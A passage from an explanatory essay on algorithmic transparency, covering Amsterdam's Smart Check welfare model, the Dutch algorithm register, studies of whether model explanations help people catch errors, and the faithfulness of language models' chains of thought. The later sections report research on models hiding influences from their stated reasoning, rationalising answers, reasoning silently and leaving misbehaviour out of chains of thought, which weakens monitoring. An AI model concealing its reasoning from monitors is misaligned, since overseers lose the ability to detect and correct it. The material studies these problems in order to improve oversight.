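| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
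| Reweighted model, in tests | Almost equal | Men, much as before |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The city's evaluation was more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produce fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The platform gives no figures for these results. Lighthouse Reports published the counts it used in its analysis, so its version is easier to check, although those counts also came from the city.

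The two accounts of bias may be compatible, because a gap can appear by chance in a pilot of this size. For example, if half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, the difference would be 22%, but a model that treated the sexes equally would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. If it wrongly flagged 264 women and 216 men, the difference would still be 22%, but a model that treated the sexes equally would produce a gap at least that large less than one time in a hundred.

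In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project. De Koning's team wanted to test for about another year, although they could not "definitely" say that the model didn't discriminate. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. Council members agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

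### Whether anyone could have predicted the result

The excess of investigations was foreseeable from the development process. More than half of the training records were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A model that learns from such records will overestimate the risk of ordinary applicants. If half of all applications deserve investigation, the odds that an application at the threshold of 0.56 does are 0.56/0.44, or 1.27 to 1. Suppose instead that the real share is 7% and that the deserving and undeserving cases otherwise look the same as in the records. Multiplying the odds by 0.07/0.93 gives 0.096 to 1, so only about 9% of the people who scored exactly 0.56 would deserve investigation.

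This calculation is rough because the 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, and they may have missed others. But anyone who knew both percentages had good reason to check the threshold before launch. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

Nobody could have found the reversal of the bias by reading the model, because it appeared only after the city had tested the reweighted model and deployed it. The cause must therefore lie outside the formula, such as in a different mix of applicants, a change in how investigators judged the flags, or chance. The investigators' judgments matter because a flag counts as wrong only if they decide it was unnecessary. Like the model in the pilot, caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, but the published evidence does not show whether the two patterns had a common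 cause.

Reading the model did allow other checks. The journalists entered a made-up applicant's details and saw how each fact affected the score, and anyone with the list of features could confirm that nationality was not on it. A reader could also object to a feature on principle, as the Participatieraad did with age. De Zwart and the council were right to expect unfairness that the city's tests would miss, but neither predicted that it would disadvantage women and Dutch nationals.

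### What outsiders could do with the disclosures

According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, when reporters filed a public records request in 2023, Amsterdam immediately gave them everything they had asked for, including code and documents. In earlier investigations of similar systems, getting such material had taken months or years.

Data protection law prevented the city from releasing individual applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests that city officials ran on the real data, returning only totals. The totals covered eight demographic groups at three stages of the project, before and after the reweighting. Outsiders could follow the model from its training to its use and see how a correction for one group affected another, whereas ProPublica had measured the results of COMPAS without its formula.

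The arrangement required some trust, since the city could have altered the totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that it had, and the results largely agreed with unpublished internal reports. The city had trouble reproducing some of its earlier analyses, including the way it had split its data for training and testing.

The city's own measurements led to the decision. The reporters' audit could not have caused it, because they published in June 2025, long after the project had ended. Groot Wassink told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. This suggests that openness influenced him because he expected the results to become known. The Participatieraad had less influence. It understood the plan well enough to get variables removed but had no power to stop the pilot.

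Openness also lets people argue that stopping was a mistake. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. His objection resembles Zerilli and colleagues' complaint that people hold algorithms to a higher standard than they do human judges. The city has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participatieraad, also considers the old process discriminatory and says the Participatieraad always said so.

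Smart Check's entry in the national register gives no pilot results, although the city last changed it in September 2025, two years after the pilot. The entry marks the system as "out of use" but still lists the advantages the city expected before the pilot: more equal treatment on almost all sensitive characteristics, better selection than by staff, and fewer unnecessary investigations. It is more detailed than the entry on holiday rentals, but a reader who relied on it would get the wrong idea of how the model performed.

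### The national register in 2026

The national government launched its Algorithm Register in early 2022. The register had 1,000 algorithms by the time of Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter to the Dutch House of Representatives about whether to require registration by law. In May 2026 it had 1,432 entries.

Registration has so far depended mainly on encouragement and political agreements. The ministries promised to register at least all their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, according to a parliamentary paper on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publications site. Other high-impact algorithms, including those that select people for checks, were to follow. In a later letter, available through the political database 1848, the government announced a study of whether general administrative law needs a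 stronger duty of transparency about algorithmic decisions.

Authorities may also withhold all or part of an entry if fraudsters could use it to adapt their behaviour, provided they can justify the exception, according to a Tweede Kamer paper from the 2025–2026 session. This is the gaming objection again. For Smart Check, it would apply more to assets, which an applicant might hide, than to previous benefits, which the city already has on file.

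State secretary van Marum promised to tell parliament before the end of 2026 whether human rights assessments of certain algorithms would become more binding. Drawing on a warning by the Dutch data protection authority, *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026) reports that from December 2027 some organisations will in any case have to carry out a test before they use high-risk AI. Smart Check underwent a human rights assessment before its pilot, so requiring one would not have prevented the problems there. A requirement to publish results after a trial would have been more useful.

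*Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (October 2026), published by Gemeente.nu, a news site for Dutch municipalities, reported that entries in the register were incomplete and that many officials found the government's guidance on algorithms too complex or had never heard of it. It called algorithms that authorities buy from suppliers a blind spot. Amsterdam had developed Smart Check in house and could give reporters the code when they asked. A city that buys its model may have to ask the supplier first, and the supplier could refuse, as Northpointe did with COMPAS.

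## Apartment prices: whether seeing a model helps people catch its mistakes

Smart Check's designers chose a type of model that an employee could read one feature at a time. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on whether reading a model helps people notice when it is wrong. The 3,800 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but they made no better use of its advice. In three of the four experiments, people who saw a model's workings were worse at correcting its large mistakes.

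### The design

The model was a weighted sum, like the lender's rule. One version used two features. It started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other version kept those weights and used six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the apartment's details and the model's prediction.

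The first experiment had 1,250 participants. About 250 saw each of four combinations (two or eight features, weights visible or hidden), and about 250 more had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

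After practising on ten apartments, participants went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Suppose someone guesses that the model will predict $1.0 million, it predicts $1.2 million, the person settles on $1.1 million, and the apartment actually sold for $1.3 million. The researchers would record:

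- a simulation error of $200,000, the gap between the person's guess about the model and its prediction
- a deviation of $100,000, the gap between the model's prediction and the person's own estimate
- a prediction error of $200,000, the gap between that estimate and the real price.

Ten of the twelve apartments were ordinary. The last two had one bedroom but two or three bathrooms. The model did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than one of the same size with a single bathroom. For these two apartments, a large deviation from the model's price was a good sign, because it meant the person had corrected an inflated price.

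### What visibility changed

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were much better than the others at predicting its output. The difference was about twelve times its standard error, too large to plausibly be chance. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. Participants with a model made better estimates than those without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions.

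On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price than people who didn't (p = 0.003, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in a thousand). The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no real price. The two-bathroom apartment did, and people who saw the weights estimated it less accurately than people who didn't. People with no model made more accurate estimates for that apartment than people who had one.

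New York prices are unusually high, and participants might have deferred to the model because they didn't know the market. So the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and divided the prices by ten. The results were nearly the same. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output, at following it on ordinary apartments, and at estimating prices. That supports the CJEU's view in CK's case that giving someone a complex formula does not explain a decision to them, although this formula was only a sum of eight terms.

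### Testing the explanation

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they learned that there would be a model, and then revised their estimates. The researchers measured the weight of advice,

|*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|,

where *u*₁ is the first estimate, *u*₂ the revised one and *m* the model's prediction. Someone who moves from $0.8 million to $1.0 million after seeing a prediction of $1.2 million has gone half way, a weight of 0.5. The weight was about the same for the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. It also made no difference if the researchers labelled the hidden model a "human expert". But this time people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the unusual apartments.

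Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons for the change. In the earlier experiments, the weights may have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout, whereas people who had already priced it themselves had looked at it without distraction. Anchoring may also have pulled participants' final estimates in the earlier experiments toward their guesses about the model's prediction, which were still on the screen. People who knew the weights could predict the model's mistake, so their guesses were high.

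The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Half the participants saw a red warning that two of the apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. One had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, so the bathrooms added $1.05 million to the model's price and the floor area only $350,000. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the weights again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices. Participants who got the warning corrected the prices more, and the remaining difference between those who saw the weights and those who didn't was not statistically significant for either apartment.

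The warning is a simple and effective remedy, but its success is weaker evidence that too much information caused the problem. Two weights are not much to take in. Someone who sees that three bathrooms account for $1.05 million also has a reason to accept the high price, and a warning would undermine that reason as well as draw attention to the layout. The researchers had recognised beforehand that people might follow a model more if they understood it. The experiment cannot show whether the weights distracted people from the unusual layout or persuaded them to accept the price.

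Either way, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model's, and hiding the model's workings until someone asks to see them. A loan officer, for example, could write down their own assessment of an application before seeing the model's score.

### Explanations, trust and fairness

An explanation can also change how people feel about a decision without helping them judge it. Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) studied 103 people in an online course who had graded each other's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for harsh or lenient graders. Some students saw only their final grade, others also read a paragraph about the adjustment, and the rest saw the paragraph, the original grades and how the algorithm had changed them. The students then answered questions that measured their trust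 on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Average trust | Grade only | With the procedure | With the procedure and original grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade lower than expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| Grade about as expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

Disappointed students who read the paragraph had more trust, but trust was lower again among those who also saw the original grades. Kizilcec suggests that the extra numbers confused them or reminded them of the bad result. The six groups averaged about 17 people each, so the exact figures are uncertain. More importantly, the paragraph told students that the algorithm corrected for bias, and it might have reassured them just as much if the algorithm had done this badly. A student who finds something wrong in the original grades could be right to have less trust.

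Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, ran the experiment mentioned earlier in which groups could change an algorithm's division of goods. Seventy-one people in 23 groups divided snacks and drinks that they could keep. Each person gave points to the items they wanted. The algorithm totaled the points each person had given to the items they would receive, and looked for the division with the largest product of these totals. For two people, a split worth 500 points to each (a product of 250,000) beats one worth 700 and 300 (210,000).

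Participants rated the fairness of the result when they first saw it, again after an explanation of the rule and a table of everyone's points, and again after they had tried changing the division and discussed it. The table had mixed effects. One woman had wondered whether the other person gave her so many items because of her sex, but she saw from the table that the other person had wanted only a few specific things. People in another group thought the division less fair after discovering that one member had received a third as many points as the others. The ratings covered the rule and the table together, so the finding that the rule alone did not help comes from interviews.

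The interviews suggest two reasons why the ratings rose once people could change the outcome. Seventeen participants said they had learned from trying alternatives that the algorithm's division might be the best available, and 26 valued being acknowledged by the others in the discussion. Every group went through the stages in the same order, so discussion might have raised the ratings even if people couldn't change anything. Seeing the scores could also discourage people from making changes they wanted. In one group, two people agreed that one should give the other an item, but dropped the idea after a third pointed out how much it would lower the giver's score.

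### Checking a language model's answer

Users of language models usually see written reasoning instead of weights, and that reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether such text helps people who cannot easily check an answer. They gave high school graduates eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an answer from DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. About 25 people saw each kind of explanation, and participants earned a bonus each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

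| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

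Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes people accept more answers, whether or not they are correct. Their figures don't support this for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The conclusion fits the results for the one-sided argument better, but each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgments, so a rise from 54% to 58% could easily be chance. Only the arguments for and against moved both rates in the right direction, and the small drop in accepted wrong answers could also be chance.

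The readers were still poor at checking answers. When they saw the full reasoning, they rejected 46% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones. By the formula given earlier for a loan officer, they would do better than someone who accepted every answer only if the model was right less than about 65% of the time.

The benefit of seeing the reasoning seems to depend on what the reader already knows. Participants who said they could not solve a problem judged correctly 46.7% of the time with the answer alone and 58.9% with the full reasoning. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested 19 undergraduates who had passed a mathematics test and found no such gain. The students judged 83.6% of competition problems correctly from the answer alone and 80.9% with the written justification. That is a difference of four judgments out of 152 of each kind, so the justifications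 neither helped much nor clearly hurt.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) offers a stronger parallel with the apartment study. Participants had information they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Like the people who saw the apartment model's weights, those who saw the AI's reasoning were less inclined to use information the AI lacked. Brief reasoning had almost the same effect as extensive reasoning, so persuasion explains this result better than information overload.

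Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. In a preliminary study with 16 people, participants gave a correct answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases. One participant had accepted an answer about grains of rice on a Go board until a source showed that ChatGPT had the wrong board size. Readers can find such an error by checking a source, but not from an explanation that repeats it.

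### Which errors readers find

Readers notice errors in a text more easily than omissions. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted flaws in AI-written moral judgments about pictures and showed one judgment to each of 800 people. Readers reported an error in 69% of the texts with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those that omitted an important step. They also reported errors in 16% of the texts that had none. Confident wording cut the odds of reporting an error by roughly 40% compared with neutral wording, but barely changed how much people agreed with the judgment. Everyone saw some reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have judged better without it.

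The apartment model's mistake was also an omission. None of its weights looked wrong, so people had to notice for themselves that the value of an extra bathroom should depend on the number of bedrooms. This may be why those experiments had such discouraging results.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found that people can do much better when the mistake is a single wrong calculation or false premise and they know to look for one. Fifty participants compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning. With plain step-by-step text, they located 95.5% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of correct texts. More of them preferred a format that states a plan before carrying it out, but with it they located only 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of correct texts. A company that chose its format by user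 preference could therefore make its system harder to check. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites a similar problem with highlighting, which can help people recognise right answers but also make wrong ones more persuasive.

The recent experiments confirm that seeing a machine's reasoning can make people defer to it when they should use their own knowledge. They also show that the older result doesn't hold in every case, because reasoning can help people who have little other information, and plain text can expose errors in individual steps.

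### Lay readers and trained auditors

Most of these participants were online workers or students who spent a few minutes on each case. Palod and colleagues, for example, expected participants to finish their whole study in about 20 minutes. Such experiments are good evidence of what happens when a company shows ordinary users a model's workings, and the results may also apply to busy caseworkers. They cannot show what a trained auditor would find given weeks, access to the data and the ability to rerun the model.

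The apartment researchers worked more like auditors. They saw the large weight on bathrooms, realised that the model would overprice apartments with too many of them, and used this to design their test cases. They acknowledge that such detailed debugging would have been harder with a hidden model. Participants, however, became worse at correcting a price when they saw the same weights.

Better tools may also help less specialised readers. *ReTrace* (2025) describes software that turns a model's reasoning into an interactive diagram. One participant said that the diagram, unlike the plain text, showed the logic behind the steps and how they connected. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes another such tool, designed after a survey of nine experienced users, eight of whom sometimes or often reviewed a model's reasoning. These reports show demand for such tools, but a feeling of understanding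 is poor evidence of accuracy, as the preferences in Lim and colleagues' experiment showed. To measure how much seeing a model's workings helps auditors, researchers would have to give trained people the same faulty system with and without access to its workings, allow them realistic time and tools, and count the faults they found.

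## Language models: stated reasoning compared with internal computation

A language model's written reasoning may not match its internal computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared the two in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) by tracing how the company's small commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59.

### Two paths to 95

Claude answered 95. When the researchers asked how it had got there, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Inside the model they found two paths that ran side by side, and neither carried anything:

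- One path estimated the size of the sum. It treated the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60 and produced a total near 92.
- The other path found the last digit. One number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and a memorised table of one-digit sums supplied the 5.

The model then combined the results. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate could be rough, since anything from 91 to 99 would have given the same answer.

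Claude's reply is a sound argument for its answer, because carrying the one does give 95 and anyone can check it. That would satisfy defenders of justifiability. But the reply is a post-hoc explanation with low faithfulness, and it would fail the CJEU's requirement in CK's credit case that a company explain the procedure it "actually applied".

Someone who believed the reply would also expect the wrong mistakes. People who carry sometimes forget to, but only when the last digits add up to ten or more. Claude's method could fail on 31 + 52, where there is nothing to carry. If the first path put the total near 89, the closest number ending in 3 would be 93, and the right answer is 83. (This mistake is invented.)

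Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another. Training adjusted its parameters until its sums were correct, regardless of the method it used. It learned to explain addition by imitating human-written explanations in its training text, which describe carrying the one. Zerilli and colleagues described something similar in people, who often invent reasons for what they did. However, people who say they carried the one usually did.

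### How the researchers traced and tested the paths

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. Part of each layer moves information between tokens. The rest consists of artificial neurons that process the information at each token separately. Reading the neurons directly reveals little, because one neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. This may be because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

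The researchers therefore worked with a stand-in. Their method, which a companion paper called *Circuit Tracing* introduces, has five steps:

1. Train a replacement model that imitates the neurons with "features", only a few of which are active at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. Label the features by looking at the text that activates them. For addition, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. On such a plot, a feature for totals near 92 would form a diagonal band, and a feature for the last digits 6 and 9 would form a regular grid.
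3. Run a single prompt and measure how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the answer. The replacement never matches the original exactly, so the researchers add "error nodes" for the difference. They copy the original's movement of information between tokens without explaining it.
4. Remove whatever contributes little and group similar features by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.
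5. Return to the original model, suppress or replace a group of features, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude and must be tested on Claude itself. One graph showed how Claude names Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas, with Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered Sacramento.

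The researchers also tested the last-digit table where the addition was less obvious. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in a list of academic references, where Claude had to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is expected if the table supplies the last digit, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

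The researchers traced the 95 in the conversation where Claude went on to describe carrying, and found the same features as for the bare sum. This suggests that Claude used the two paths in conversation too, rather than switching to the schoolbook method.

The researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even these examples cover only a small fraction of what the model does. In one, an important step changed how information moved between tokens, and the method cannot explain such changes.

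The method was still not routine in late 2026. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, say it can distinguish faithful computation from rationalisation but is labour-intensive and limited to individual examples. Nobody could use it to check why a bank's model refused each of ten thousand mortgages. For most decisions, people have only the model's own written explanation.

### Testing a chain of thought with a planted hint

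Claude described carrying the one after it had already given its answer. But a chain of thought comes before the answer and becomes part of the model's input as it continues, so the text can affect the result. Companies train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought because this helps the models solve harder problems.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the faithfulness of models' chains of thought in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same kind of test on 12 models with published parameters. A model first answers a multiple-choice question, say with B. The researcher asks again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint counts as having influenced it. The researcher then checks whether the chain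 of thought acknowledges the hint or argues for C without mentioning it. If a hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 50 of them, the faithfulness rate is 25%.

By Young's account, Chen and colleagues found that rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1. They also studied training that led models to exploit hints more often to earn rewards. The models mentioned exploiting the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

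The 12 models Young tested changed their answers to match a hint in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Individual models' rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not clearly more faithful. The acknowledgment rate also varied widely with the type of hint.

| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
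| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

The models were most likely to leave social pressure out of their stated reasoning. That is unfortunate for readers, because an ordinary question is more likely to include the user's opinion than a stolen answer key.

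The rates depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Young mainly used another language model to judge whether the answer depended on the hint. A second method first searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and counted any match as an acknowledgment. For the professor hint, the second method gave a rate of 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from the main judge, which suggests that models often mentioned the professor without stating that the professor's opinion had determined their answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with the main judge, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues had found. This difference does not show that models have become more faithful, because Young's hints were more explicit and the model may have changed in the meantime.

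Some of the switches may also have happened by chance, since Young asked each question without a hint only once. In those cases, the hint had no influence for the model to acknowledge. This matters most for the hint about an earlier conversation, because answers changed in only 650 of the 5,976 runs that included it.

A model's use of misleading hints may be easier to detect than its use of helpful ones. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that holds more widely, a model that gets the right answer from a source it should not have used will seldom mention the source, and the correct answer will not reveal the problem either.

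Commercial models have the same problem. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), researchers added misleading hints to medical questions. Claude followed the hints in 80% of cases, ChatGPT in 74% and Gemini in 85%. Claude acknowledged the hint about half the time, and the other two almost never did. If a doctor mentioned a mistaken hunch while asking for a second opinion, the model could agree and give a medical argument for it.

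### Record, rationalisation or necessary working

These tests show that the chain of thought is not a complete record of what decided the answer. They leave open whether it is a rationalisation, written to fit an answer the model has already reached, or working that the model needs to reach the answer.

Models do sometimes rationalise. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of its own tracing research, describes a mathematics example in which Claude first decided what number the calculation should end at and then found steps that led there. A reader may have no way to notice this. For *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a model to reason this way. In one problem, the task is to find the fewest swaps that would make the string 10001111001110 alternate between 1 and 0. The answer is −1, meaning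 impossible, because the string has eight 1s and six 0s. The researchers gave the model this answer in the prompt and asked for plausible reasoning to go with it. The reasoning in the training examples was the same text that they used for an ordinary model, and only the prompt was different, so someone who saw the text alone could not have told whether it was written to find the answer or to justify it.

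The argument that a model sometimes has to write out its reasoning rests on its architecture. A model has a fixed number of layers, 18 in the one *Circuit Tracing* describes, and outputs a token after each pass through them. A calculation that needs more successive steps than the layers can perform has to continue over several tokens, with the intermediate results written down. If those results were nonsense, the answer would usually be wrong. On this view, a chain of thought for a hard problem has to include the work, even if it omits other influences on the answer, such as a professor's opinion.

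There is good evidence that a model's written reasoning affects its answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into models' reasoning, and the answers changed substantially. When asked about their answers, the models rarely mentioned the inserted text. Qwen3-235B mentioned it in 17.9% of the cases where the insertion was blatantly inappropriate. The models' later accounts of their answers were about as unreliable as Claude's claim that it carries the one when adding.

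Jia and Mu tested whether the importance of a model's written reasoning depends on how hard the task is. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its written working, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B normally solved 86.5% of the school mathematics problems, and only 3.9% of the alterations to its working on these led to a wrong answer. It normally solved 57.9% of a set of hard reasoning problems, and 40.9% of the alterations on those led to a wrong answer. Part of this gap could have come from the kind of alteration, because they had changed numbers in the first set and inserted false statements in the second. But when they changed numbers in the working for harder arithmetic problems, 64.5% of the alterations led to a wrong answer. They conclude that written reasoning is "decorative" on easy tasks and "load-bearing"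 on hard ones.

The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. A student who finds a 7 in their notes where the question has a 2 will use the 2, but that doesn't mean the notes are decorative. The model still had access to the question and could have corrected the altered reasoning in the same way. It recovered from most of the alterations even on the hard problems.

In the same study, Jia and Mu tried a probe, which takes fewer resources than circuit tracing. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, here to predict whether the model would ignore the altered step, correct it or follow it. The probe appeared to be right 99.9% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 75.0% when the researchers used better labels for the three behaviours, which was still much better than always guessing the most common one. However, pushing the model's activity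 in the direction the probe had identified did not change its behaviour in any of 11,556 runs, so the probe had apparently found a sign of the behaviour rather than a cause that could be used to control it.

A chain of thought can be useful without being a full record of the model's computation. Young attributes this argument to Baker and colleagues, who distinguish a strict requirement that the text match the computation from a weaker one that it reveal behaviour people care about. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* supports the weaker claim. It reports experiments in which reading the chain of thought exposed more misbehaviour than watching a model's actions alone, and longer chains typically revealed more. Suppose the reasoning of the mortgage bank's model mentions a childhood address in half the cases where the address mattered. Those mentions would give an auditor an excellent reason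 to investigate, but the lack of a mention in other cases would be poor evidence that the address played no part.

### Hard problems without written working

The argument that models need to write out their reasoning depends on how much they can do without writing. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) called readable reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for safety and asked companies to consider how their development decisions might damage it. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that this damage was under way. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

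Researchers measured the hardest mathematics problems a model could solve without writing any steps, rating difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no model they had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Both figures are estimates and concern only mathematics, but they mean that a model may no longer need to show its working on problems that once required it. Jia and Mu's three models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, which is small for 2026, so the tasks that were hard for them would be easy for Astra.

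A model's abilities without written reasoning may differ from its behaviour when it is free to write. Astra seems to have changed in both respects. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought it did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI acknowledges the effect in the system card, which describes its tests of the model. In a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI reports that Astra's chains of thought contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

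OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes. One is better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Researchers measure success at this by perplexity. If a model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

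(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens each time. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining are better at reasoning without a chain of thought.

The reference to *Polymer* suggests why. Writers of reference lists don't put "1959 plus 36 makes 1995" before the year, so a model has to do the sum silently to predict the year. Ordinary text leaves out many steps like this, and every improvement in filling them in is an improvement in silent reasoning. If this is right, companies cannot easily avoid the effect, because they are trying to lower perplexity.

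draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gives further evidence of the link with perplexity and adds that Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which sends each token through the same layers several times before it writes anything. Eighteen layers used four times allow 72 successive rounds of processing, so the model can do more of a calculation between one written word and the next.

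### How training changes what a model writes

After pretraining, companies train models with reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts, a program or a person scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Rewarding reasoning that looks good can make the reasoning worse, even though it seems a natural way to improve it.

Suppose a bank trains a language model to forecast repayment. The model gets 1 point for each correct forecast and loses half a point whenever its chain of thought mentions where the applicant grew up. Using the childhood address raises its accuracy from 75% to 80%. (The figures are invented.)

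| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ignores the address | 0.75 |
| Uses the address and writes about it | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Uses the address without writing about it | 0.80 |

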